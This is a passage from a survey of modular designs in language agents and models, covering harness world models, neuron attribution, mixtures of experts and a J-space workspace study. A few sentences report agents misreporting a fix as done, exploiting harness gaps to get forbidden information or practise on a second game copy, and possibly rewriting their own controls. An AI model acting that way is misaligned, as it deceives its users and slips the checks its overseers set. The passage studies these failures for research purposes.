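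The actions earn a reward for final success and another for a high q. This looks like the arrangement Byrnes warned about, in which a system can raise its scores by judging its own plans leniently. Zhang and colleagues try to prevent this by giving the two parts of the text different rewards, so that the words of the forecast are rewarded for accuracy and not for optimism. Both rewards still adjust the same weights, so the separation is in the training signal rather than the mechanism.

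The table shows average scores on seven sets of questions that the model answered by searching Wikipedia. The columns differ in whether the recorded tasks in the first stage contained forecasts.

| Later training | First stage without forecasts | First stage with forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Examples without forecasts | 38.2 | 39.9 |
| Examples with forecasts | 37.4 | 41.8 |
| Examples without forecasts, then ordinary reward training | 46.1 | 45.2 |
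| Examples with forecasts, then ordinary reward training | 47.0 | 49.1 |

In the first two rows, teaching the format of a forecast helped only the model that had already seen forecasts in the first stage. The other model learned to write something that looked like a forecast but was often wrong, which Zhang and colleagues call the format-capability gap. The gap looks less absolute in the lower rows, where forecasts slightly helped that model too after ordinary reward training. The full method, with its special rewards, reached 50.6, compared with 48.4 for the best rival that started from the ordinary first stage. The improvement on competition mathematics was smaller.

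This shows that a model can learn to do some of the work of a world model and a critic. The main comparison was only with other ways of training the model, so it doesn't establish whether learning this work inside the model is better than giving it to separate modules outside. Running the same small model in a MAP-style harness would test this more directly.

### Moving the world model outside

Upreti and colleagues instead recommend moving an agent's knowledge of its situation into explicit structures. They observe that in a typical agent this knowledge is scattered over the weights, the prompts, the stored notes and the code of the harness, where it is hard to inspect or correct. For example, a formal description of each tool could list what must be true before the agent uses it and what will be true afterwards, and a separate record could hold the user's goal. The language model would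 propose an action, a symbolic program would check it against these structures, and the agent would then act and update them.

In the tea example, the entry for the kettle might include the facts that the kettle needs power and that its light comes on when it starts heating. If the light stayed off, the program would retract the belief that the water is warming and any conclusions that depended on it. A language model may instead interpret the reading to fit what is already in the prompt. The owner could also open the record and see that the robot now considers the kettle broken.

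Upreti and colleagues illustrate what can go wrong without such a record, using the example of a coding agent that has to repair a failing test. The agent corrects a comparison in the program, and the test then fails for a different reason. While editing the file again, the agent accidentally restores the original mistake and then, without running the test, reports that it is fixed. Each step could look reasonable by itself, but the agent has no stable record of what it has already changed.

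They predict that agents with explicit world models will be better at keeping track of a task, revising plans and noticing their own errors, even when they complete no more tasks than other agents. They haven't tested this. Explicit world models may also hurt performance, since Rodionov's agents often scored lower when they had to keep a simulator. But he measured performance in games, and a model that people can read and correct might be worth having even if it slows the agent down a little.

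Zhang and colleagues' forecasts are readable too, but they offer less control. Correcting a sentence in a forecast changes what the agent considers at that moment, but not the knowledge in the weights that produced the sentence, so the same mistake can return in the next task.

### Are the outer modules temporary?

Some of them probably are. Mondal and colleagues say they added the Monitor because language models tended to break the rules of a task, and the Orchestrator to determine when MAP should stop. A model that reliably follows the rules and stops at the right point doesn't need a harness that prompts for these checks separately. The researchers also suggest training smaller models for the roles, which would put into the weights what MAP currently puts into prompts. Designers may still want a separate check when an error would be serious, and Rodionov's verification agent came first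 in every comparison.

Functions also move out of the model and into the harness. Voyager saves the code its model writes for making a sword, so the harness can run it again without the model having to regenerate it. Some systems move skills in both directions. XTX, an agent for text-based games, saves its most successful attempts in episodic memory and periodically uses them to train a small language model. Soar's chunking does something similar.

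Other jobs of the harness are much harder to move into the model. Fixed weights can't record where the robot put the saucepan this morning, and text can't turn on a hob without a program that acts on it. Training a model continually might eventually replace some of its stored notes, but Sumers and colleagues point out that storing text is faster and uses fewer resources. A note saying that the kettle is broken is also easier to delete once somebody has repaired it.

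The value of a permission system depends on the model not controlling it. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a harness that treats everything the model writes as a proposal. The software that hosts the agent decides which proposals to carry out, asks the user to confirm some of them, and keeps a record that people can replay. Jin, Jiao and Tong don't claim that this guarantees safety. Sumers and colleagues likewise suggest that designers decide, for each memory, whether the agent may read it and whether it may write to it. Their example is a shopping assistant that can add to its records of customers but can't change its own code.

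This comes closer to enforcing fixed rules than Byrnes's steering code, which the agent might decide to rewrite. But the boundary holds only if the harness has no gaps. Rodionov's early harnesses let an agent find out which game it was playing, search the web, or start a second copy of the game to practise on without affecting its score. He found one clear case of an agent getting information it wasn't supposed to have, and one apparent case of an agent using a second copy. He closed these gaps before the experiments but notes that an agent could still try to edit its own settings to turn web search back on, though he has not seen one do so.

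## Specialised circuits and experts inside one trained network

Programmers decide how to divide a language agent's harness, but developers usually train the language model inside it as a single piece, without assigning some units to grammar and others to arithmetic. Training may still produce specialised parts if they help the network do different kinds of work. Researchers look for these parts by tracing circuits, which are sets of units that together carry out a particular computation, and checking whether different tasks use the same circuits.

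Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Researchers usually call the units in the feed-forward part neurons.

### Tasks borrowed from neuroscience

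The largest test so far is by Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They took their categories from research on the human brain, which suggests that people use partly separate networks for four kinds of thinking:

- The language network, mostly on the left side of the brain, responds more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. Damage to it can impair language while sparing reasoning.
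- The multiple demand network is active in many difficult tasks, including mathematics, logic and reading computer code.
- The theory of mind network is active when people think about what others believe, want or feel.
- The physical reasoning network is active when people judge how objects will behave.

The researchers tested six language models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion weights, on 46 tasks: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning, 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning. Every question belongs to a minimal pair, two versions that differ slightly but have different answers. In one arithmetic pair, "132 - 129 =" becomes "130 - 129 =", so the answer changes from 3 to 1. In a social pair, Ali has just won or just lost a competition, and feels joyful or sad. In a physical pair, a flashlight shines on rough charcoal, which absorbs the light, or on a steel blade, which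 reflects it. For each model, the researchers analysed only the pairs in which it answered both versions correctly.

### Finding the neurons behind a task

A minimal pair helps to separate the neurons that matter for the answer from those that respond to something else in the question. Han and colleagues gave each neuron i an attribution score:

attribution[i] = (z[i](original) − z[i](alternative)) × ∂L/∂z[i].

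Here z[i] is the neuron's activation, and L measures how much higher the model scores the original question's answer than the alternative question's. The last term, the slope of L, measures how sensitive L is to that activation.

Suppose the original text is "The keys on the table", which should be followed by "are", and the alternative is "The key on the table", which should be followed by "is". The table gives invented numbers for three neurons.

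| Neuron | Activation for "keys" | Activation for "key" | Slope | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

Neuron A scores highest because its activation differs between "keys" and "key" and it also influences the verb. Neuron B's activation differs more, but it hardly affects the verb. Neuron C strongly influences the verb, but its activation is the same in both cases, so it can't help the model choose between "are" and "is".

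The score estimates what would happen if a researcher replaced the neuron's activation with its value from the other version. The estimate can be inexact because the slope can change between the two values. However, the formula gives every score from two runs of the model and one backward calculation. Replacing the neurons one at a time would take a separate run for each, and the smallest of the six models has 1.3 million neurons.

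The researchers added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, or 1,311 to 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either set. If two sets of 1,000 neurons have 100 in common, the overlap is 100/1,900, or 5.3%.

### Overlap and damage

The average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain, meaning they shared about 23% of their top neurons, and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains, which shared about 6%. A clustering program also sorted the tasks into four groups by their overlaps, without using the domain labels. The groups largely matched the four domains, with a score of 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

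Attribution only estimates which neurons matter, so Han and colleagues also tested them by ablation. They took the top neurons for one task and replaced their activations while the model did another. For example, they might take the neurons for addition, ask the model what a short program prints, and give those neurons the activations they would have had for a slightly different program. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

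| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

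Language was the most separate domain. The evidence for a social module is much weaker, because the difference between its loss within the domain and its loss across domains was not statistically significant. Formal reasoning strongly influences the headline figure, since its 20 tasks account for about two thirds of the same-domain pairs. If all four domains counted equally, the average loss within a domain would be about 19 points, still several times the loss across domains. Each of the six models showed the same pattern.

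A household robot built around one of these models might therefore misjudge the cold kettle if its physical reasoning neurons were damaged, but still write a fluent message asking for help. The researchers saw something similar when they asked a model what would happen to a rubber band left in a hot car. After they disabled physical reasoning neurons, the model wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions. When they disabled language neurons instead, it got the physics right but made grammar and spelling mistakes. This was a single example, and they had to disable 5% of the neurons to make the effects visible.

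### Is it only the wording?

Physical questions mention objects and materials, and social questions mention people and feelings, so a method that detected similar wording might sort the tasks in much the same way. To check this, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, an old model with only 124 million weights. GPT-2 answered both versions correctly for 77% of the language pairs, but for only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social pairs. It did worse on the last three than the 25% expected from guessing because it usually gave the same answer to both versions.

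The overlap between its tasks was 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the larger models. Without the language tasks, its ratio fell to 1.6 and was barely distinguishable from chance.

This is good evidence that the questions alone don't produce the pattern, but weaker evidence that networks divide themselves as they become competent. GPT-2 hardly distinguished between the paired reasoning questions, so attribution had little to trace. Repeating the analysis at several points during one model's training would be a better test.

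The researchers also tried to recover the four domains from the text of the questions. The best measure of similar wording scored 0.39, compared with 0.78 for the neurons on the same scale. Tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons than their wording would predict.

### How much of the network is separate?

The main comparison covers only the highest-scoring 0.1% of neurons. When Han and colleagues widened the selection, the domains looked less distinct. With the top 5% of neurons, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Larger sets overlap more even by chance, so the gap was bound to narrow somewhat, but the ablations also became less selective. In one model, disturbing the top 5% for a task lowered performance by 43 points on tasks in the same domain and 17 points on tasks in other domains. The separation is therefore strongest among the most important neurons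 and doesn't divide the whole network into four.

Even among those neurons, tasks in the same domain have less than a quarter in common, so a domain looks more like a group of partly related circuits than a single module. Different domains also overlap. In the smallest model, tasks from different domains share about 80 neurons, whereas two random sets of the same size would share one or two.

The size of the losses also depends on how the researchers disturbed the neurons. Their main method gives the neurons information that points to a wrong answer. When they instead set activations in one model to zero or to an average value, the losses within a domain were only 1.5 to 8.5 points, though still larger than the losses in other domains. Much of the ability evidently survives without its top neurons, which suggests that the rest of the network can do similar work.

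The analysis leaves out the attention parts of the network. It also scores neurons only at the last token before the answer, so it could miss neurons that contribute earlier in the question. The tasks are short, and none requires an agent to carry out a plan over many steps. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same question template, which may increase the overlap between them.

The comparison with the brain is also incomplete, because many of these tasks have not been tested on people in a scanner. The researchers assigned each task to a domain based on what neuroscientists generally think the corresponding brain network does, and they describe these assignments as well-motivated hypotheses. Some neuroscientists object to separating the form of language from its use, or think the evidence for a language network relies too heavily on one kind of brain scan.

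These four domains are subject areas, whereas the modules in the designs discussed so far are mostly defined by jobs such as remembering, predicting or evaluating. Finding neurons for physical reasoning does not show that the network has a world model separate from a critic, because the same neurons might help it both to predict that a pan will heat up and to judge that this would be dangerous.

### Circuits that can do a task alone

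Han and colleagues showed that disturbing certain neurons harms performance on a task, but not that those neurons are enough to perform it. A stricter approach is to look for a circuit that still performs the task when the rest of the network receives misleading information. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for such circuits for ten tasks in five models of 2 to 8 billion weights. Five of the tasks concern the form of language, such as choosing "is" or "are", and five concern its use, such as recalling a capital city or keeping track of which object is in which box.

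Their circuits consist mainly of connections between attention heads, the units of the attention part, and whole feed-forward blocks. To test a circuit, they run the original question but give every connection outside the circuit its value from the alternative question. They then calculate the circuit's faithfulness:

F = (m[C] − m[0]) / (m − m[0]).

In this formula, m is the score of the intact model, m[C] is the score with only the circuit intact, and m[0] is the score when every connection carries the alternative's values. If the intact model scores 0.8, the fully altered one −0.6 and the circuit 0.59, the circuit's faithfulness is 1.19/1.4, or 85%, the level the researchers required. On average, the smallest circuit used 0.7% of the connections and the largest about 3%.

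If the models had one module for the form of language, the circuits for those five tasks should overlap strongly. Their median overlap was only 15%, compared with 11% between circuits for form and circuits for use. Some of the overlap came from feed-forward blocks that appeared in every circuit.

Hanna and colleagues then tested each circuit on the other tasks. Circuits for form tasks had a median faithfulness of 11% on other form tasks, and circuits for use tasks had 14% on other use tasks. Between the two groups, the medians were only 1% and 5%. All these figures are low, but when the researchers grouped the tasks by them, the form tasks formed a separate cluster. The separation was clearer when they analysed whole components or individual neurons. They argue that this test reflects how much each connection matters, whereas counting shared connections treats them all as equal.

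The two studies disagree less than their headline results suggest. Two tasks can depend on the same feed-forward block but on different neurons within it, so a network can have both a shared backbone and specialised neurons. Hanna and colleagues' neuron circuits also included roughly a quarter of the model, and the domains in the later study already looked much less distinct at 5%. These networks probably have specialised neurons at the top of the ranking and many general-purpose neurons further down, some of which may hold representations that many tasks use.

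### Searching with fewer assumptions

Badr AlKhamissi and others had earlier used a method from neuroscience, called a localizer, to look for specialised neurons. They compared a model's activity on sentences with its activity on lists of made-up words and picked the neurons whose activity differed most. According to Han and colleagues, disabling these neurons confirmed their role in language, but the method gave mixed results for reasoning.

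Hanna and colleagues doubt the language result too. Some neurons are up to 20 times as active as others in the same layer, so they are likely to show large differences in almost any comparison. Setting these highly active neurons to zero can ruin a model's overall performance, so a drop in language ability afterwards is poor evidence of a language module unless other abilities survive.

All these studies begin with categories that people chose, whereas Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, let a program find the groups. The program starts with a table of how active each neuron is on each text sample, and divides both the neurons and the texts into a fixed number of modules. It then moves neurons and texts between modules one at a time, looking for an arrangement in which each module's neurons have high average activity on that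 module's texts. It multiplies this average by a score for balanced module sizes, because otherwise it might produce one huge module and many tiny ones.

Yu and colleagues report that the modules in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights correspond to meaningful topics and show a hierarchy of functions. This makes it less likely that specialisation is only a product of the categories neuroscientists use. The study can't show how separate the modules are, though, because its method puts every neuron into exactly one module, even if the neuron helps with everything.

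The researchers also chose the number of modules, trying 5, 10, 15 and 20. In the smallest model, average activity within the modules rose with each increase, from 0.47 to 1.05, while the balance score fell, largely because the same neurons and texts were spread over more groups. Neither measure indicates a natural number of modules. The grouping is also based on activity, and a neuron can be active without affecting the answer.

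### Experts and a router

Developers can also build divisions into a network before training it. In a mixture of experts, each layer contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to a few of them. In most language models of this kind, the experts replace the feed-forward part of the layer, while the attention part is shared.

The router multiplies the numbers that represent the token, x, by a table of trained weights to produce a score r[i] for each expert. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

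p[i] = exp(r[i]) / (exp(r[1]) + exp(r[2]) + … + exp(r[N])).

The router chooses the experts with the highest probabilities and adds up their outputs, weighted in proportion to those probabilities. Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0.1 and −1, which give probabilities of about 0.64, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.03. If the router uses two experts, it scales the first two probabilities to add up to 1, so the layer's output is 0.73 times the first expert's output plus 0.27 times the second's. The other two experts do not process this token.

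OLMoE, an openly available model, has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers and uses eight per layer for each token, so only about one billion of its seven billion weights are active at a time. Developers use this arrangement mainly for efficiency. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025) compares it to the specialised regions of the brain, but the router equation does not assign subjects to the experts.

Left alone, a router may send almost everything to a few experts. An expert that gets more tokens receives more training, becomes more useful, and so attracts still more tokens. Developers often prevent this by adding a load-balancing penalty to the training error, in proportion to

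N × (f[1]P[1] + f[2]P[2] + … + f[N]P[N]),

where f[i] is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i and P[i] is its average probability. With four experts and one expert per token, suppose every token goes to the first expert, whose average probability is 0.7. The penalty is then 4 × 0.7 = 2.8. If tokens and probabilities are evenly spread, it is 4 × 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 1. The fractions are counts and have no slope, so training reduces the penalty by lowering the probabilities of overused experts.

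Load balancing can make experts less likely to specialise by subject. If a batch of training text is mostly arithmetic, the penalty rises when the router sends all of it to one arithmetic expert. An expert for a rare subject would also receive too few tokens. The easiest way to give every expert a similar number of tokens may be to divide them in a way that no person would choose.

### What ordinary experts come to do

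Even so, experts that developers introduced for efficiency can come to do different things. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Brains and Models*, studied this in OLMoE by damaging its experts one at a time. They replaced an expert's weights with random numbers, tested the model on grammar and on judging whether sentences have similar meanings, and then restored the expert. For each ability, they ranked the experts by how much performance fell when each was damaged, then damaged the most important ones together.

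Damage to the experts most important for grammar produced speech resembling Broca's aphasia, a disorder in which people speak with effort and leave out grammatical words. Damage to those most important for meaning produced something closer to Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but makes little sense. The grammatical problems came from damage spread over many experts, while the problems with meaning came from more localised damage.

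So at least one of these abilities doesn't fit inside a single expert. As with Jonas and Kording's transistors, an expert whose loss harms grammar may do some general operation that the grammar test depends on. When Wang and colleagues froze the damaged experts and trained the rest on everyday conversations, the model recovered part of its ability, so the experts' jobs can change even though the boundaries between them are fixed.

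### Training experts for particular subjects

In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) tried to make the experts match recognisable functions. Their model, MiCRo, has four experts in every layer, for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. The first three correspond to the brain's language, multiple demand and theory of mind networks. The fourth corresponds to the default mode network, which is active when people remember, imagine or follow a long story. MiCRo has no expert for physical reasoning.

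The researchers began with an ordinary trained language model and made four copies of each layer, including its attention part. A router sends each token to one copy. Training then had three stages:

1. They trained the experts on 3,055 examples of step-by-step reasoning. Another language model, GPT-4o, had labelled each sentence as language, logic, social or world, and this label determined which expert processed the sentence's tokens.
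2. They froze the experts and trained only the router on the same examples, so that it learned to choose an expert without the labels.
3. They trained the whole system end to end on 939,000 ordinary examples, with no labels.

The experts largely kept their subjects during the third stage, which made up most of the training, although nothing forced them to. Unlike the block labels that Glasmachers criticised, MiCRo's labels affected training, because they determined which examples each expert learned from first. The copies already differed when end-to-end training began, so keeping the same division was probably easier than finding a new one.

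Across 1,000 short sentences, the router's probability of choosing the social expert also correlated at 0.7 with people's ratings of how much each sentence was about mental states. These ratings were not used in training. The early layers relied mostly on the language expert and the later ones on the other three, although nobody had trained the model to do this. Han and colleagues found a similar order in ordinary models, where the early layers contained language neurons but hardly any neurons for the three kinds of reasoning.

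AlKhamissi and colleagues built five versions of MiCRo, from models with 135 million to 3 billion weights. They compared each with an ordinary model and with a version that had four experts but no assigned subjects, both trained on the same amount of data. On tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, the two larger Llama versions did as well as or better than their counterparts without assigned subjects. The 1-billion-weight version was clearly better, but the 3-billion-weight version was significantly better on only some of the tests. Assigning subjects therefore seems to reduce performance little, if at all, at this scale. Nobody has shown this for models near the size of today's leading ones.

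Removing the logic expert greatly reduced scores on two sets of mathematics problems, while removing the social expert slightly improved them. In a broad test of general knowledge, some groups of subjects depended on one expert and others on several. Many tasks in a varied reasoning test also needed more than one. Removing the language expert sharply reduced performance on every test.

### Engineered and functional boundaries

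The last result differs from what Han and colleagues found. In their models, disturbing language neurons lowered scores in other domains by less than half a point. MiCRo's language expert is indispensable for mathematics too, because it does much of the early processing of every question. One possible explanation is that the neurons in Han and colleagues' study mainly help to choose the right form of the next word, since the researchers scored them only at the end of the question. "Language" therefore seems to refer to a narrower function in their study than in MiCRo.

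Whether experts specialise also depends on which parts of the network are separate. When AlKhamissi and colleagues gave each expert its own feed-forward part but had all experts share attention, as most mixtures of experts do, clear specialisation failed to appear at some model sizes. Specialisation did appear in all five models when each expert had its own copy of the whole layer. Even these experts are not encapsulated in Fodor's sense, because whichever one processes a token can use information from all earlier tokens, including those that other experts processed.

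A network can specialise without separate experts. In *CORTEX*, Meng, Tang and Wong (2026) train an ordinary network on text labelled by subject and compare how each subject would change a small group of weights, such as one attention head. If several subjects would change the group in similar ways, it mostly joins a shared module and learns from all of them. If one subject would change it strongly and in its own direction, it mostly joins a module for that subject. These assignments are partial and can change during training. *CORTEX* reports better results than ordinary training and several mixtures of experts on six artificial tasks, such as copying and reversing sequences. The method suggests that a good division needs a shared part as well as specialised ones, and four equal experts have no shared part.

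A prompt can also shift a model towards one subject without changing its weights. Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, made six versions of a language model, each focused on one subject, such as numbers or social matters. They made some sets of versions by prompting and others by further training. They used each version's internal activity to predict brain scans of people listening to stories or reading. In all 18 combinations of model, method and set of scans, the versions tended to predict activity relatively well in the brain regions for their own subjects, and the result was statistically significant in 12.

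An engineered boundary between experts lets a designer see which expert handles a token, send more work to another, or switch one off. But all four of MiCRo's experts began as copies of the same trained network, so each started with everything that network had learned. Switching off the social expert may therefore leave information about people in the other three.

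## A shared workspace found inside a language model

Specialised parts are of little use unless they can share their results. When one part of the household robot registers that the kettle's light is off, the parts that search memory, choose an action and write messages may all need that information. Connecting each of ten modules directly to every other would take 90 channels, and each might have its own data format. A shared store needs only ten channels for writing and ten for reading, which can all use the same format. The difficulty is choosing what to store, because if the store held everything, each module would have to search through it all.

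### Global workspace theory

In 1988 the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the brain has a store of this kind. In his global workspace theory, specialised processes for vision, language and movement work in parallel and mostly in isolation. They compete to place content in a small workspace, and whatever gets in becomes available to all of them.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache later worked out with Jean-Pierre Changeux how neurons might do this. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache describe a network of neurons with long connections that amplifies one piece of information and shares it across the cortex. About a quarter of a second after a stimulus, activity either spreads suddenly through this network and sustains itself, or dies away. They call this spread ignition.

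The theory is about conscious access, which means that information is available for reasoning, report and the control of action. Whether it also explains subjective experience is a separate dispute. The theory doesn't fully solve Fodor's problem, because something still has to choose what enters the workspace. Working memory plays a similar role in the Common Model, although designers lay out its buffers in advance.

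AI researchers have also tried to build workspaces into neural networks. Yoshua Bengio's "consciousness prior" and the shared workspace that Anirudh Goyal and colleagues proposed for transformers both pass information through a bottleneck. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a workspace that nobody had built in. They studied the company's own models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

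### The Jacobian lens

People can usually put the contents of conscious access into words, so the researchers searched for activity that could influence the model's output, either immediately or later. They looked in the residual stream, which holds a long list of numbers for each token. Every layer reads from this list and adds to it. After the last layer, a fixed table, W, turns the list into a score for every possible next token. In the middle layers, the list also contains information that may never appear in the output.

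Their method, the Jacobian lens, works as follows:

1. Run the model on a piece of ordinary text and save the residual stream, h[ℓ, t], for each layer ℓ and token position t.
2. Calculate how a tiny change in each number in h[ℓ, t] would change each number in the final layer, at the same position and at every later one. A table of such slopes is called a Jacobian.
3. Average these tables over positions and over 1,000 texts. The result is one table for each layer, J[ℓ] = average of ∂h[final, t′]/∂h[ℓ, t], where t′ is never earlier than t.
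4. To read a particular residual stream, multiply it by J[ℓ], rescale the result, apply W, and convert the scores into probabilities with softmax, the formula that routers use:

lens(h[ℓ]) = softmax(W · norm(J[ℓ]h[ℓ])).

The result is a ranked list of words. The averaging matters because activity can affect the model's output for reasons specific to one text. For example, if a prompt tells the model to answer "no" when a story contains a spider, activity representing a spider makes "no" more likely. Over many texts, this effect mostly averages out, but the activity still makes the word "spider" more likely.

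The logit lens, an older method, applies W directly to the middle layers. It finds much of the same content but is less reliable in earlier layers. The tuned lens trains a table to predict the model's final output, so it tends to show the answer instead of the steps that led to it.

### The J-space and the swap

The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction in the residual stream, called a J-lens vector. There are more of these vectors than numbers in the stream, so long combinations of them could match almost any activity. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only short combinations. They define the J-space as all patterns of the form

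c[1]v[1] + c[2]v[2] + … + c[k]v[k],

where each v is a J-lens vector, no c is negative, and k is usually at most 25. The part of a residual stream that such a combination can match is its J-space component.

To test what a concept does, they swap it for another. Suppose the stream contains the vector for "spider" with a strength of 5 and the vector for "ant" with a strength of 1. They exchange the two strengths and leave everything else alone:

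new h = h + (5 − 1)(v[ant] − v[spider]).

If later layers use this part of the stream, the model should continue as if it had been dealing with an ant.

### Five tests

If the J-space is a workspace, the model should be able to report its contents, change them on request, reason with them, and use the same item for many purposes. It should also be able to do routine processing without the J-space.

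To test what the model can report, the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was prominent in the lens, and when they swapped it for "Rugby", Claude named rugby. Some connection is inevitable, because the lens picks out activity that influences words. The researchers therefore also obtained representations of concepts without the lens, by recording the model's activity just before it answered requests such as "Tell me about [concept]". They split each representation into its J-space component and the rest. The J-space component accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variation in activity, but had a much larger effect than the rest on what the model reported.

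They also used this approach to study reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model first has to identify the animal. "Spider" appeared in the lens although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, a swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at an earlier layer than swapping the answer, which suggests that the swap didn't work only because the "spider" vector already contained some of the answer "8".

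The table shows how often swapping each part of a representation worked. In the naming task, a swap succeeded if the new item became one of the model's five most likely answers. In the two-step task, the answer that follows from the new item had to become the model's top answer.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
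| The J-space component of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the concept's J-space activity held constant | 0% | 6% |

Comparing the bottom two rows shows that activity outside the J-space influenced some answers, but mostly by causing later layers to add the new concept to the J-space. This is good evidence that the J-space helps produce the answers and doesn't merely reflect a decision made elsewhere.

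The evidence that the model can control its J-space on request is weaker. In one example, Claude copied a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2. Its output contained only the sentence, but the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". However, mentioning a concept in the prompt was enough to put it in the J-space on most trials, and telling the model to concentrate on it added only a little. Telling the model that the concept was irrelevant reduced its presence well below that level. When the task was to count the characters in a line silently, between 14% and 56% of Opus 4.5's top-ranked numbers were correct, depending on the wording of the instruction.

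Gurnee and colleagues tested whether one item can serve many purposes by making the same swap in prompts that asked different things. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent to match. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 swaps produced the right new answer, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the vectors for number words may not match how it represents numbers.

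The clearest evidence that routine processing can bypass the J-space comes from tests on eight short passages whose language was not named in the prompts. In one example, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it only had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

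Sometimes information enters the J-space only when a task needs it there. A model that continues a text with fixed line lengths has to count the characters in each line, but the lens showed no numbers during this task. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared, and changing those in the forties to numbers in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same change didn't affect where the model put its line breaks.

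### What the model loses

The researchers also suppressed the J-space more generally. At each token, over a range of layers, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors, except those for words the model was already likely to output next. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this as deleting the J-space entirely. That is an overstatement, because the J-space often holds more than ten active vectors.

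Even with the strongest version of this ablation, the model could still judge whether sentences were grammatical, classify their sentiment, extract answers from a passage and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance on translation, summarising, completing analogies and writing sonnets dropped well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5.

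Performance on mathematics fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps hold some of what the J-space would otherwise have to hold. If so, the notes in a language agent's prompt could partly do the same job as its J-space.

The division between routine and flexible tasks isn't always obvious. Removing J-space content hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, but greatly reduced it on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict whether a new task will need the J-space.

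### Layers, capacity and connections

The J-space behaves like a workspace only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model's layers. Before that, the lens shows little that makes sense, either because the early layers contain no such content or because the method can't read it. In the last few layers, the lens mostly shows the next word of the output.

Within the workspace layers, about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once, and together they account for less than a tenth of the variation in activity. These vectors don't necessarily each represent a separate idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in the J-space at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. When it read a list of animals, nearly all 80 soon appeared, including ones it had not reached yet, so the vectors seem to have represented the category as a whole.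 After the list switched to another category, the animals disappeared within a few tokens.

If the J-space is a shared store, many parts of the network should be able to use it. In the workspace layers, the feed-forward parts amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, but amplified the output directions of ordinary neurons no more than random ones. Some attention heads were also unusually good at copying J-space content from one token to later ones. To test these heads, the researchers planted a concept in the J-space while the model was reading a prompt, then asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought. The model normally named the concept in 54% of trials. This rate fell to 9% when they disabled the 1% of heads that copied J-space content best, but disabling randomly chosen heads didn't reduce it.

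Anthropic invited several outside researchers to respond and published their views as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In one commentary, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues who study AI consciousness point out that the lens selects vectors for their influence on later output, so their strong effects inside the network are not very surprising. This objection applies mainly to the amplification result. Disabling the copying heads gives better evidence of a shared mechanism, although Butlin and colleagues note that these heads may carry only fragments of the J-space.

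### Reasoning that never reaches the output

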